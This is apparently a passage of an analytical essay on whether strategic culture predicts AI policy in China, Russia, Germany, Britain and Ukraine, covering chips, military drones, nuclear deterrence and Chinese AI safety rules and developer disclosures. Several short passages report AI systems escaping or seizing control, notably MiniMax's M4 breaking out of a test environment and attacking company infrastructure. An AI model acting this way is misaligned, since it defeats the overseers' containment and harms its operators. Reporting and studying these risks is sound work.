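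When Washington offered to sell better chips, the forecaster would probably have wrongly expected Beijing to accept them gratefully. Someone who took the encirclement tradition seriously would have had a better chance of predicting Beijing's response. So would someone who had studied Huawei's interests or remembered ZTE, which is why the tradition deserves only part of the credit. It is most useful as a warning that Chinese self-reliance will probably outlast the controls that made it urgent, and that American concessions on chips will win less goodwill than American officials hope.

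A better test may come if Chinese chips become as good as Nvidia's. Chinese chipmakers would then need no protection, and a brief interruption in foreign supplies would do little harm. If Beijing still kept American chips out of ordinary commercial data centres several years later, industrial ambition and supply risk would be weak explanations, and the case for the encirclement tradition would be much stronger.

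## Testing encirclement and military tradition: Russia and the armed forces

China's record only partly supported the encirclement tradition as an explanation, because industrial ambition explained most of the same decisions. Russia should be a stronger case for it, since Napoleon and Hitler both invaded the country and Vladimir Putin says openly that the West wants to contain it. Armed forces should also be a strong case for strategic culture, because the strict version of the concept concerns the use of force, and officers learn their profession's beliefs from textbooks and journals that researchers can read.

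### What a siege mentality predicts

Leaders who fear encirclement should give AI high priority, make the essential parts at home and refuse rules that foreigners write.

Putin's speeches fit all of this. In September 2017 he said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) cites an argument that he was responding to the AI plan China had published that summer. In 2023 he warned against a Western monopoly on AI (Reuters, *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly*, 2023). In the same speech he called Western models "xenophobic" and accused them of cancelling Russian culture (Meduza, *‘Cancellation in the digital space’*, 2023). Two years later he asked for a national task force on home-grown models, which he called vital to Russian sovereignty (Bryanski, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, 2025).

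The official strategies fit this pattern. The first, in 2019, focused mainly on science and economic growth, though it listed technological sovereignty among its principles. Putin called AI a military priority in 2020, and the defence ministry adopted a concept for using it in 2022. The 2024 revision presented AI as essential to Russia's independence and information security. In November 2026 Putin proposed updating the strategy again, to run until 2036 (Vedomosti's *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* (2026)). He said that Russia must set its own requirements for the safety and behaviour of its models, and must never be in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops (Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026)).

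Putin also has ordinary reasons to want AI. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) explains that the Kremlin hopes AI will make up for a worker shortage that began with demographic decline and that the war in Ukraine made worse.

The prediction about foreign rules is less well supported than the speeches suggest. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, the Russian scholars Pomozova and Litvak (2025) quote the 2024 strategy as requiring that laws and ethical norms "should not hinder the pace" of AI development. Trump's officials would agree with that. Pomozova and Litvak also find that Russia wrote its AI ethics documents later than the United States, the EU and China did, and was trying to catch up with them. The principles in all these documents are much the same, and a government that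 distrusted foreign rules on principle would be unlikely to borrow so many. Russia did vote against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, but so did India, which has no comparable conflict with the West.

### Buying from the enemy

Technological sovereignty is the easiest of these predictions to check, because chips can be traced to their manufacturers. Western governments first imposed serious sanctions on Russia in 2014, after it seized Crimea, so leaders who feared encirclement had eight years to prepare for worse before 2022. Russian companies designed their own processors, Elbrus and Baikal, but relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them until it stopped in 2022. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russian AI, used Nvidia chips in the supercomputer it built in 2019.

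China's government, which has a similar tradition, later limited imports of Nvidia chips that it was free to buy. China had chipmakers to protect and Russia had almost none, so industrial ambition now seems a somewhat better explanation for the Chinese limits than it did before.

Sanctions have since made the dependence obvious. Russia's supercomputers date from before the full-scale invasion, and in May 2026 Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, went to China to ask for its best chips and apparently did not get them, according to a Reuters story summarised in Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026). Smugglers fill part of the gap. *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, a study by the Ukrainian think tank Kontur, estimates that about $4 billion of export-controlled chips have reached Russia since 2022, and that sanctioned electronics cost twice what they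 did before the war. Kontur wants tighter sanctions, so it has a reason to stress how much gets through.

Russian companies are also turning to Chinese models, which are cheap and run on Russian servers (The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026)). Nobody in Beijing can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded, so open weights address Putin's fear of a foreign shutdown, but not his fear that a model trained on foreign values will pass them on to millions of Russians.

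Sberbank's own interests explain part of the policy. The bank makes the GigaChat models and organises AI Journey, the annual conference where Putin gives his main speeches on AI (NEI Magazine, *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*). It also helped to write the 2019 strategy. In July 2026 Putin signed a law that defined "sovereign" and "national" AI models for the first time (Sputnik's Arabic service, 2026). Any preference for such models would favour Sberbank and its rival Yandex. The state oil company Rosneft, which has to buy AI rather than sell it, said it was technically unworkable to require that only Russian companies develop and train models, on Russian data. The people who run Rosneft and Sberbank grew up with the same history of invasion, but they disagree because Sberbank would gain from the requirement and Rosneft would pay for it.

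### Why fear did not build an industry

Pomozova and Litvak cite a 2023 index that ranked Russia 19th in the world for AI infrastructure and 39th for research, behind New Zealand and Greece. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sberbank, puts Russian models only about six months behind Chinese ones and 12 months behind the best American ones (Vesti, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*, 2026). He was describing his own product on state media, but he still didn't claim that Russia led in anything, and he blamed the gap on access to chips.

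Fear gives a government a motive to build a frontier model, but building one also requires chips, capital and engineers. Israel, South Korea and Taiwan all have hostile neighbours and strong technology industries, while Iran and North Korea feel at least as besieged but have weak technology industries. Access to American technology and foreign investment predicts the strength of these countries' industries far better than fear does.

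Russia lost much of that access by its own choice. In December 2022 its digital minister said about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year. In 2024 the Dutch parent company of Yandex sold its Russian business, kept some of the engineers and became Nebius, which now builds AI data centres outside Russia with Nvidia chips. The war has also damaged the infrastructure that remains in Russia. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sberbank and Yandex data centres that held about 11% of the country's capacity, and The Moscow Times reports that Yandex permanently lost some customer data.

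A defender of the cultural account could argue that fear of encirclement led Putin to invade Ukraine, the invasion brought the sanctions, and strategic culture therefore explains the weakness of Russian AI. Each step is plausible, though historians will argue about the first for decades. But the same tradition then predicts both a great effort to lead in AI and the ruin of that effort, and a forecaster in 2017 would have had to say which would prevail. Russia was also well behind before 2022, so the war can explain only part of the gap.

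It isn't even clear that the effort was large. In his November 2026 speech, Putin noted that the most advanced models need enormous investment and warned that banks that lend for such projects may not get their money back. The warning is sensible given that he has a war to pay for, but it would be odd coming from someone who believes that the leader in AI will rule the world.

### Three armies and an earlier revolution

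The best case that culture shapes how militaries adopt technology predates the AI boom. In *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), the Israeli scholar Dima Adamsky compared how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel adopted precision-guided weapons, sensors and battlefield computers from the 1970s on. All three faced roughly the same technology but adopted it in different orders.

| Country | What happened | Adamsky's cultural explanation | A rival explanation |
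|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Officers worked out the theory by the early 1980s, but the forces got few of the weapons | A tradition of forecasting war from general theory, led from the top | Soviet industry couldn't make the electronics, and American weapons threatened Soviet tanks |
| United States | Engineers built the weapons in the 1970s, and a theory followed around 1990 | Faith in technology, and a habit of solving one problem at a time | America had the industry, and the 1991 Gulf War showed what the weapons could do |
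| Israel | The air force used such weapons with great success in 1982, but theory came in the 1990s | Improvisation and a distrust of theory | Frequent wars left officers little time to write |

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, argued in 1984 that new conventional weapons were approaching nuclear weapons in their effect. Andrew Marshall's office at the Pentagon later built on Soviet writing to explain to Americans the military significance of their own weapons.

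Adamsky seems right to treat the Soviet habit of military theory as a tradition, though a realist could say that the Soviets theorised because they couldn't build the weapons. Soviet officers had been ambitious theorists since the 1920s, when they began to plan deep attacks by tanks and aircraft, and Soviet factories built thousands of tanks in the 1930s, so the habit didn't depend on a lack of industry. However, the state of Soviet electronics explains the shortage of smart weapons in the 1980s well enough.

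Applied to AI, Adamsky's pattern implies that Russian officers will write a great deal about the technology before they have much of it, and that Israelis will use it in combat before they have a settled doctrine. The forecast for Russia held up well only until 2022, but the one for Israel has held up well, since Israeli officers described the fighting in Gaza in May 2021 as the first AI war.

### What Chinese and Russian officers expect

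Puranen and Kukkola read Russian and Chinese military journals, books and newspapers from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the discussion of AI into themes. They used these themes to identify seven basic Russian assumptions and six Chinese ones. Both sides expect AI to speed up command, fill the battlefield with robots and give a decisive advantage to whoever controls information best. Both also measure themselves against the United States.

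Russian and Chinese writers differ over how far AI will change war. Russian writers mostly treat it as a new tool for familiar tasks, such as directing fire or planning purchases, and some estimate that it could make weapons five to 15 times as effective. They want AI to support a commander and say little about reorganising the army. Chinese writers expect humans and machines to form a "hybrid intelligence", and shifting groups of people and drones to replace traditional units. One Chinese book predicts three phases, with AI doing routine analysis until about 2030, drone swarms acting with less and less human control around the 2050s, and AGI commanding whole formations at some distant date.

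Russian writers also tend to see AI as a danger to nuclear deterrence and national sovereignty, while Chinese writers see a chance to leap ahead of the United States. Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China's position as a rising power may explain this. If so, competitive position would predict the difference, since rising countries welcome disruption, unlike those trying to keep their rank. The preference for a human commander is harder to explain by either country's position. It fits an older Soviet practice of giving commanders automated systems that follow fixed rules, so tradition is a more plausible explanation for it.

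All this describes what officers write, and Puranen and Kukkola caution that the Russian debate never matched what the armed forces were preparing to do. In China, politics may also keep the theory from being put into practice. The Communist Party has always insisted on commanding the army, and a leadership that worries about disloyal generals may not want to give software command of formations. If regime survival drives the decision, the Chinese army should keep people in charge for longer than its theorists expect.

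### Germany and Britain

*Multi-layered discourse shaping military AI*, a University of Tartu thesis, makes the boldest cultural claim about military AI. Realism implies that if AI brings military power, every country that can afford it should pursue it, yet some rich countries have done little. The thesis compares Germany with Britain, which it treats as similar in the conditions realists care about but different in how people talk about military AI. It analyses the dominant public arguments in each country, then measures how much each has done by counting applications, collecting expert assessments and looking for specific policies and doctrines. Germany was cautious in its arguments and limited in its practice, while Britain was enthusiastic and did far more. The thesis concludes that norms, ethics and identity explain this difference better than realism does.

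The comparison counts policies and doctrines as practice, but they consist of the same kind of language that the thesis treats as a cause, so some of the match is built in. Britain also differs from Germany in more than its arguments: it has nuclear weapons, a closer intelligence partnership with the United States, and a recent history of fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. With only two countries, any of these could explain the result.

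German policy since 2022 is a better test, because the threat changed suddenly while German history stayed the same. Three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion special fund for the armed forces. That April, after a decade of argument, parliament agreed to arm the military's drones. In 2023 the government chose a young German company, Helsing, to help supply AI for electronic warfare on its Eurofighter jets. By 2025 the army was ordering attack drones from Helsing and another start-up, Stark, and parliament had exempted most defence spending from the constitutional limit on debt.

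The scope of German military AI changed within about three years of a threat appearing. If culture had set that scope, the change should have been slower, perhaps taking a generation. The drone decision is a partial exception. The parties in Scholz's coalition had agreed to it in late 2021, before the invasion, so coalition bargaining partly explains it.

Culture does better at explaining why Germany waited. Britain was flying armed drones over Afghanistan by 2008, while Germany did not agree to arm its own until 2022. This fits Desch's concession that culture may explain why a state is slow to adjust. German caution also persists in the conditions attached to the new weapons. The coalition agreement that accepted armed drones also rejected lethal weapons wholly outside human control. But British policy insists on human involvement too, so this condition is less distinctively German than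 it sounds.

### Similar plans, different obstacles

Like Germany and Britain, other countries are growing more alike. Researchers who surveyed defence AI in 25 countries in late 2023 and early 2024 found that the armed forces had strikingly similar plans. Most hoped to improve what they already did by analysing more data and making decisions faster, but few could be more specific. All described data as their most important strategic asset, and nearly all held that people must control the machines. Many were copying how the Pentagon had organised itself for AI.

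A survey of official plans will find more agreement than a survey of how countries actually fight, and countries that copy one model aren't independent evidence. Still, a forecaster who expected each of the 25 traditions to produce its own approach would have been badly wrong. Threats explained many of the differences, as with Greece and Turkey, which were each preparing for a conflict with the other.

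How an armed force carries out its plan depends a great deal on how it buys equipment. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that institutions, rather than technology, hold the United States back. American defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to use. Officials fix the requirements early, then test and certify the system against them, and by the time troops receive it the enemy may have changed tactics. Each step has a defensible purpose, such as preventing waste or keeping weapons within the law, but together they reward officials for producing accurate, reliable and well-documented systems, not for delivering cheap ones within a month.

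Ruzic treats this as a set of rules that any country could adopt or drop, though one could also call it a bureaucratic culture. The distinction matters for forecasts because a legislature can change a purchasing rule in a year. Britain may soon test this, as one of its defence ministers wants to cut procurement from six years to two.

### What the war in Ukraine changed

Comparing Russia and Ukraine comes close to a natural experiment. Their armies grew out of the same Soviet force, and in 1991 their officers had attended the same academies and read the same manuals. If that inheritance determined how they used AI, we would expect both armies to have waited for generals to work out a theory and pass it down.

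Russia and Ukraine both adapted their drones during the war. Ruzic describes how the Russian manufacturer ZALA improved its Lancet, a loitering munition that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. Soldiers reported problems such as short range or a weak warhead, and engineers changed the design within weeks. Ukraine went further. Volunteers raised money for particular units, a government body called Brave1 moved commercial technology to the front, and programmers worked close enough to the fighting to update software between attacks. By spring 2025, one AI-guided Ukrainian drone, the Bumblebee, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions.

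Both sides also came to use AI in much the same way because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres of flight. Software that can recognise a tank and hold it in view lets the drone finish the attack after the link fails. Ukraine created a separate military branch for drones in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025.

Ruzic argues more broadly that constraints such as sanctions made Russian weapons more effective by forcing engineers to choose cheap and fast designs. The evidence for this is thinner. Russia claims that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets, which nobody outside Russia can confirm, but the Lancet would be economical even at a much lower rate. If a Lancet costs $35,000, each hit costs about $45,000 at the claimed rate and $140,000 if only one in four succeeds, while the targets often cost several million dollars. The larger problem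 is that the Lancet was picked as an example because it succeeded. The same sanctions left Sberbank without chips, and Ruzic acknowledges that scarcity can also degrade an army. The Lancet itself also flew with smuggled Nvidia parts.

Ruzic and Kontur also disagree about how autonomous the Russian drones are. Ruzic writes that their software selects targets without meaningful human review. Kontur knows of no fully autonomous Russian drone, and mostly finds software that recognizes targets and guides the drone in its final approach. Kontur's account is more convincing, because a Ukrainian group that wants stronger sanctions would have good reason to report fully autonomous drones if it had found them.

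Some differences between the Russian and Ukrainian armies lasted. Ukraine has relied more on volunteers and small, competing firms, which fits both its political habits since 1991 and the circumstances of a state that was short of money and fighting for survival. But battlefield pressure changed both armies faster than anyone would have predicted from their shared tradition alone.

### Deterrence and nuclear decisions

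Drone crews learn within days whether an idea works. People who plan for nuclear war get no such feedback, because two nuclear-armed powers have never fought one. Inherited ideas should therefore matter more in nuclear uses of AI than anywhere else in military AI.

Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence, and that this difference could be dangerous. Zatsepina is replying to the realist Kenneth Waltz, who held that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious because anyone can calculate what a nuclear war would do. In the familiar Western version of deterrence, a state threatens retaliation and hopes never to carry it out. Russian "strategic deterrence" continues through peace and war, and combines military and non-military pressure to shape what an opponent does. It deliberately uses ambiguity and early, limited escalation.

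AI becomes part of this problem when it sorts warnings and suggests responses. In a hypothetical example, Russia moves missiles as a signal. A Western system built on Western assumptions classifies the movement as preparation for an attack and recommends a higher alert. A Russian system built by people who expect constant Western pressure then classifies the alert as the next stage of a campaign. Both systems work as designed, but each makes the other side look more threatening and leaves officials less time to notice the mistake. Zatsepina calls this inadvertent escalation, to distinguish it from an accident or a deliberate attack.

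The article makes a conceptual argument and does not claim that Russia has put AI into its nuclear decisions. Two systems with identical assumptions might also escalate, because there have been too few nuclear crises to train them on. Researchers could separate these causes in a war game by giving the same model the same crisis several times, changing only whether its instructions came from Russian or American doctrine, and seeing whether its advice changed. If it did, they would still have to show that officers follow such advice. The Soviet officials who built the Perimeter launch system disagreed about how much to automate. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

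Culture seems to predict how armed forces use AI better than it predicts whether or how fast they adopt it. Threats, money and chips determined adoption and its speed in Russia, Germany and Ukraine. Tradition helped predict the Russian preference for a human commander and the order in which three armies took up smart weapons, but it failed to predict how Russians would develop the Lancet once they were under fire. Forecasters should therefore give culture the most weight when predicting peacetime doctrine and nuclear planning, and much less once an army can see what works.

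## Predicting a rival's safety choices: what China was expected to do and what it did

People in the AI industry tell Thompson that America can't slow AI down unless China does, and that China won't. Analysts have been forecasting how China would handle the dangers of AI since at least 2018, often by reasoning from its culture, so their forecasts can now be checked against what China did.

China's record on AI safety looks different depending on whether one examines statements, rules or practice. A warning in a Party journal isn't binding until it becomes law, and a law changes little until officials enforce it. Developers can also change their practice without being required to. People who say that China takes AI safety seriously, or that it doesn't, have often looked at only one of these three kinds of evidence.

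### Four forecasts from culture

In March 2018 Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, told a conference in Beijing that Chinese people were less sensitive about privacy than others and would often trade it for convenience. Foreign commentators cited this as a reason to expect Chinese AI companies to have more data and fewer rules.

Later that year, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, called China's political culture "techno-utilitarian" in his book *AI Superpowers*. He expected Americans to argue at length over the ethics of self-driving cars, while Chinese officials would allow the cars on the roads once they seemed likely to save lives overall.

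The idea that Chinese philosophy makes people calm about AI comes from more careful work, including a 2021 collection of essays by Chinese philosophers that Song edited. By September 2026, the idea had been reduced to one line in the machine-written summary above a Straits Times article.

Other writers expect caution. Thorbecke (2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*) describes Beijing as "notoriously obsessed with control" and infers that officials have little reason to leave autonomous machines unchecked if that threatens the Party's hold on power. The Straits Times article also started from Beijing's love of control, but suggested that officials who can cut the power and arrest people needn't worry. Which forecast is more plausible depends on whether officials believe they could stop a dangerous system. They mostly seemed to in September 2026, when CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, reported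 that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable. One bad accident could change that belief, and nobody can predict its timing from Chinese tradition.

### Privacy, cars and chatbots

China passed a general privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law, in August 2021. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and it lets regulators fine them up to 5% of annual turnover. In July 2022 regulators fined Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing company, about $1.2 billion for breaking this law and two others. The United States had no general federal privacy law at the time.

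Li's claim about public attitudes was doubtful. Chinese internet users attacked his remark immediately, and in 2019 a law professor, Guo Bing, sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that wanted to scan his face. He won damages. But the 2021 law doesn't prove that Chinese people value privacy highly. Beijing was reining in its technology companies that year, and Didi had angered regulators by listing its shares in New York. Government bodies may still process personal data when their duties require it, so the law restrains companies far more than it restrains state surveillance.

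Kai-Fu Lee's forecast about cars also did badly. Waymo opened rides without a safety driver to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Baidu got its first permits for a similar paid service, in Wuhan and Chongqing, almost two years later. In March 2025 a Xiaomi car crashed seconds after using driver assistance, killing three people, and within weeks the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise such systems as autonomous driving. Baidu's delay isn't proof of Chinese caution, since Waymo may simply have had better technology in 2020, but it does contradict the idea that China would go first because it minds danger less.

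Chatbots are a clearer case. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without needing anyone's permission. Baidu unveiled its chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, after regulators had approved it. China's rules on generative AI had taken effect that month, following rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on synthetic images, audio and video in January 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the drafting of all three sets of rules.

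A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 sets out how developers should test chatbots before releasing them to the public. The developer assembles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of harmless ones, since it could otherwise pass by refusing everything. The list of risks begins with political ones, such as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Officials therefore tolerated less risk than Kai-Fu Lee's account implies, but they were mostly concerned about speech.

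### How a rule gets made

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, traced the origins of these rules in "China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made" (2023) and a 2024 sequel. He describes the process as a funnel. When a problem arises, Party ideology and Xi Jinping's priorities affect how urgent it looks. Scholars, journalists, companies and think tanks then argue over how to define the problem, and ministries turn some of their ideas into regulation.

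The algorithm rules, for example, go back to 2017, when the *People's Daily* attacked the news app Toutiao for feeding readers whatever they liked to click on. Such feeds threatened the Party's ability to decide what people read. In 2020 a Chinese magazine described delivery riders whose apps gave them so little time that they ran red lights, and the CAC later added protections for workers managed by algorithms. Companies also influenced the process. Researchers at Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfake", and the CAC adopted the term.

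This process tracing leaves cultural accounts a modest role. Someone who knew the Party's beliefs could have predicted that it would object to losing control of the news, but the clause about delivery riders depended on a good piece of journalism.

China's generative AI rules changed as more ministries became involved. In April 2023 the CAC alone published a draft that made developers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final version in July, co-signed by six other bodies including the planning and industry ministries, asked only for effective steps to improve data quality. It also exempted research and any service not offered to the Chinese public. Outside experts helped shape the amendments, according to an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Zhang also explains that Chinese rules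 for frontier AI rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, and don't require regular red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

### Official warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have acknowledged larger dangers since at least November 2023, when a vice-minister of science and technology represented China at Bletchley Park and China joined the declaration that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration contained no specific commitments. A year later, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but with no way to verify it. These endorsements are still somewhat informative, because Beijing doesn't endorse every such text. Two months before the nuclear statement, it declined to back a broader document on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit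 in Seoul.

The most detailed official treatment of these dangers comes from TC260, a standards committee that the CAC supervises. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, noted that the committee's first AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024, dealt substantially with frontier risks and mentioned that AI might copy itself and try to seize control from humans. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), Version 2.0 replaced a fixed list of risks a year later with a method for managing AI throughout its life cycle. The new version also warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) found its proposed remedy, better assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying.

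Version 3.0, from September 2026, covers loss of control and the dangers of combining AI with biology. Thorbecke presents loss of control as an addition, but the 2024 version already had it, so the change is in emphasis. None of the three frameworks is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while holding back from new binding rules.

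Around the end of 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term (AI Safety in China). This ranking reflects a low estimate of the danger rather than a willingness to accept it, so concern should grow as the danger approaches. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion". According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

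*Qiushi* didn't call for a slowdown, and the warning may be only the journal's own view. But if philosophy had made Chinese officials calm, they should have stayed calm as long as the philosophy didn't change. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans see each new safety incident as part of a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders look at the evidence without starting from that conclusion. If he is right, their views may change faster than a cultural explanation would suggest, in whichever direction the evidence points.

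Binding law is changing more slowly. China added a clause on AI when it revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 (AI Safety in China), and officials recently announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) explains an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which a chatbot provider is liable only if it was at fault. Under the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the developer's duty of care, and the standard is stricter when the AI controls a robot. Chinese judges are therefore treating autonomous machines with more suspicion than ordinary software, which one would not expect from a culture at ease with such machines.

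### A map of the agencies

Sheehan's funnel ends in the ministries, which Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, groups by their priorities. Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the main Chinese debate is between control and speed. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC favor control. The National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology favor speed, and both are responsible for getting AI adopted across the economy. The science ministry and some researchers care about frontier risks but have much less power. Military writing shows little sign of support for restraint.

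Lee's main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with risks to political security, such as a convincing fake video of a senior leader that could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology, but didn't ask for slower development.

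The map fits the generative AI rules of 2023 well, because the CAC's strict draft became looser after the planning and industry ministries joined in. It also fits the frameworks, which a control agency's committee wrote. But Lee drew the map after these events and acknowledges exceptions, such as the industry ministry helping to issue rules on labelling AI content.

The same ministry's interest in testing looks like a bigger exception, because an agency that cared only about speed would be unlikely to test models for safety. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) links this interest to a state-led effort to build a common safety test. CAICT, a research institute under the ministry, had already been running tests since 2024. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), placing two in its high-risk category,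 nine at medium risk and the other four lower.

The exception is less puzzling because the new test addresses problems such as data leaks and false answers, which put off the hospitals and factories that the ministry wants as users of AI. CAICT also kept most of its results anonymous, so it could press developers to fix flaws without embarrassing them. The industry ministry does seem to want safety, in the sense of products that work. A revised map would group agencies by the dangers that threaten their own missions, as the theory of bureaucratic politics predicted.

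Even the revised map leaves out the commerce ministry, which helped write the export controls of October 2026, and the foreign ministry, which speaks for China on a slowdown. All the agencies also answer to the same Party leadership, which can overrule any of them. Still, the map does better than a national attitude to risk, which can't explain why two ministries in the same country want different rules.

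The planned life-cycle legislation is a chance to test the map by making predictions in advance. If the CAC leads the drafting, the firmest duties should concern content and data. If the industry ministry leads, they should concern reliability, with more help for companies that adopt AI. Strict duties to prevent loss of control, with penalties, would be unexpected under the map and would suggest that the top leadership had become worried enough to intervene.

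### What the 3.6% measures

Because the rules for frontier AI leave so much to developers, what developers do matters more than the rules. Commentators often cite a finding by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, that only 3.6% of Chinese model releases came with a safety report. Reuters reported the figure on 9 October 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, and no safety disclosure for 813.

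Only nine models, about 1%, had a result at or before launch. The other 22 results came later, so the 3.6% figure includes results that did not accompany a release. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 in January 2025 and published a safety evaluation with a paper in *Nature* that September.

The count covers only what companies publish, and DeepSeek reportedly evaluates its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, as SCSP notes. The count also gives small models the same weight as large ones. A company that published a thorough report on its flagship and nothing on 19 minor versions would score 5%, even though it had covered the model most likely to be dangerous. Finally, the figure can't show a national difference without an American count made in the same way. American companies have also released models without safety reports, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and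 xAI did with Grok 4, whose report came some weeks after launch.

American developers usually publish long reports on their flagship models, though, so the gap was probably real. It began to narrow in autumn 2026.

| Developer | What it changed in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | Carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3, then released the weights in stages |
| Moonshot | Reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
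| Tencent | Limited the cybersecurity data used to train Hy4 and published an 81-page account of the model and its risks, including outside tests |
| Alibaba | Added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed |
| DeepSeek | Commissioned an outside test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control, then published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models |
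| MiniMax | Kept some abilities of M4 out of the public version |

Thorbecke describes most of these changes and says Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of frontier risks. Chang (2026) reports the limits on training data in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*. Ma (2026), writing for the state-run Global Times in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, dates MiniMax's restrictions and DeepSeek's policy to about the start of December.

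### Why developers became more careful

More capable models best explain the timing. In August 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. MiniMax said that its M4 model could break out of an isolated test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure, which MiniMax then had to strengthen. Several of the new restrictions concern the ability to carry out cyberattacks, which had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos in April. The explanation based on competitive position predicted that China would become less calm about AI risks as its models improved, and this has happened among developers.

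Foreign markets explain the disclosures better than they explain the restrictions. Chinese developers depend on foreign customers, who may want to see test results but have less reason to want a weaker model. European regulation adds some pressure, as the European Commission's power to fine developers of the most powerful general-purpose models was due to begin in August 2026. DeepSeek's new policy uses the phrase "systemic risk", which is the AI Act's term for the dangers of these models. That could be a coincidence, but a company hoping to sell in Europe would have good reason to choose it. MiniMax, however, offers the abilities it withheld only to approved research institutions inside China, which looks more like concern for national security than an attempt to please foreign buyers.

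Chinese regulation had less direct influence, since no binding rule required any of this. According to SCSP, a developer's most immediate worry is usually a violation involving politically sensitive content, which can threaten its future business. But companies that expect a new law often start complying early, partly in the hope of shaping it.

Concern for reputation probably contributed too. Tencent (2026) presented its plan to publish Hy4's weights and safety documents as part of a commitment to responsible open-source AI, less than four weeks after Reuters publicised the embarrassing 3.6% figure. But Zhipu had begun its staged release by early September, a month before the Reuters report, so the figure can't have started the trend.

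Schaefer adds industrial strategy. On this view, Beijing wants to supply the developing world's AI and write the global rules over the next ten years, so tighter regulation and slower releases make sense. That may be right, but the same strategy could also have explained quick releases, which would have won users in developing countries, so it is hard to test. The other causes are easier to tell apart. If capability is the main cause, developers would restrict dangerous abilities even in models they sell only at home, and leave weaker models alone. If reputation is the main cause, they would publish reports on all their prominent models and restrict as little as possible.

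More careful releases don't make the models safe. In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai laboratory tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of losing human control were already present. A company's plans can also conflict with what its founders say. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, says that AI which improves itself will require international cooperation, while Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

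The four cultural forecasts can now be graded separately on words, rules and practice.

| Forecast | Words | Rules | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese people care little about privacy, so companies will face few limits | Public anger at Li's remark counts against it | Wrong: the 2021 law | Wrong about companies, closer to right about the state |
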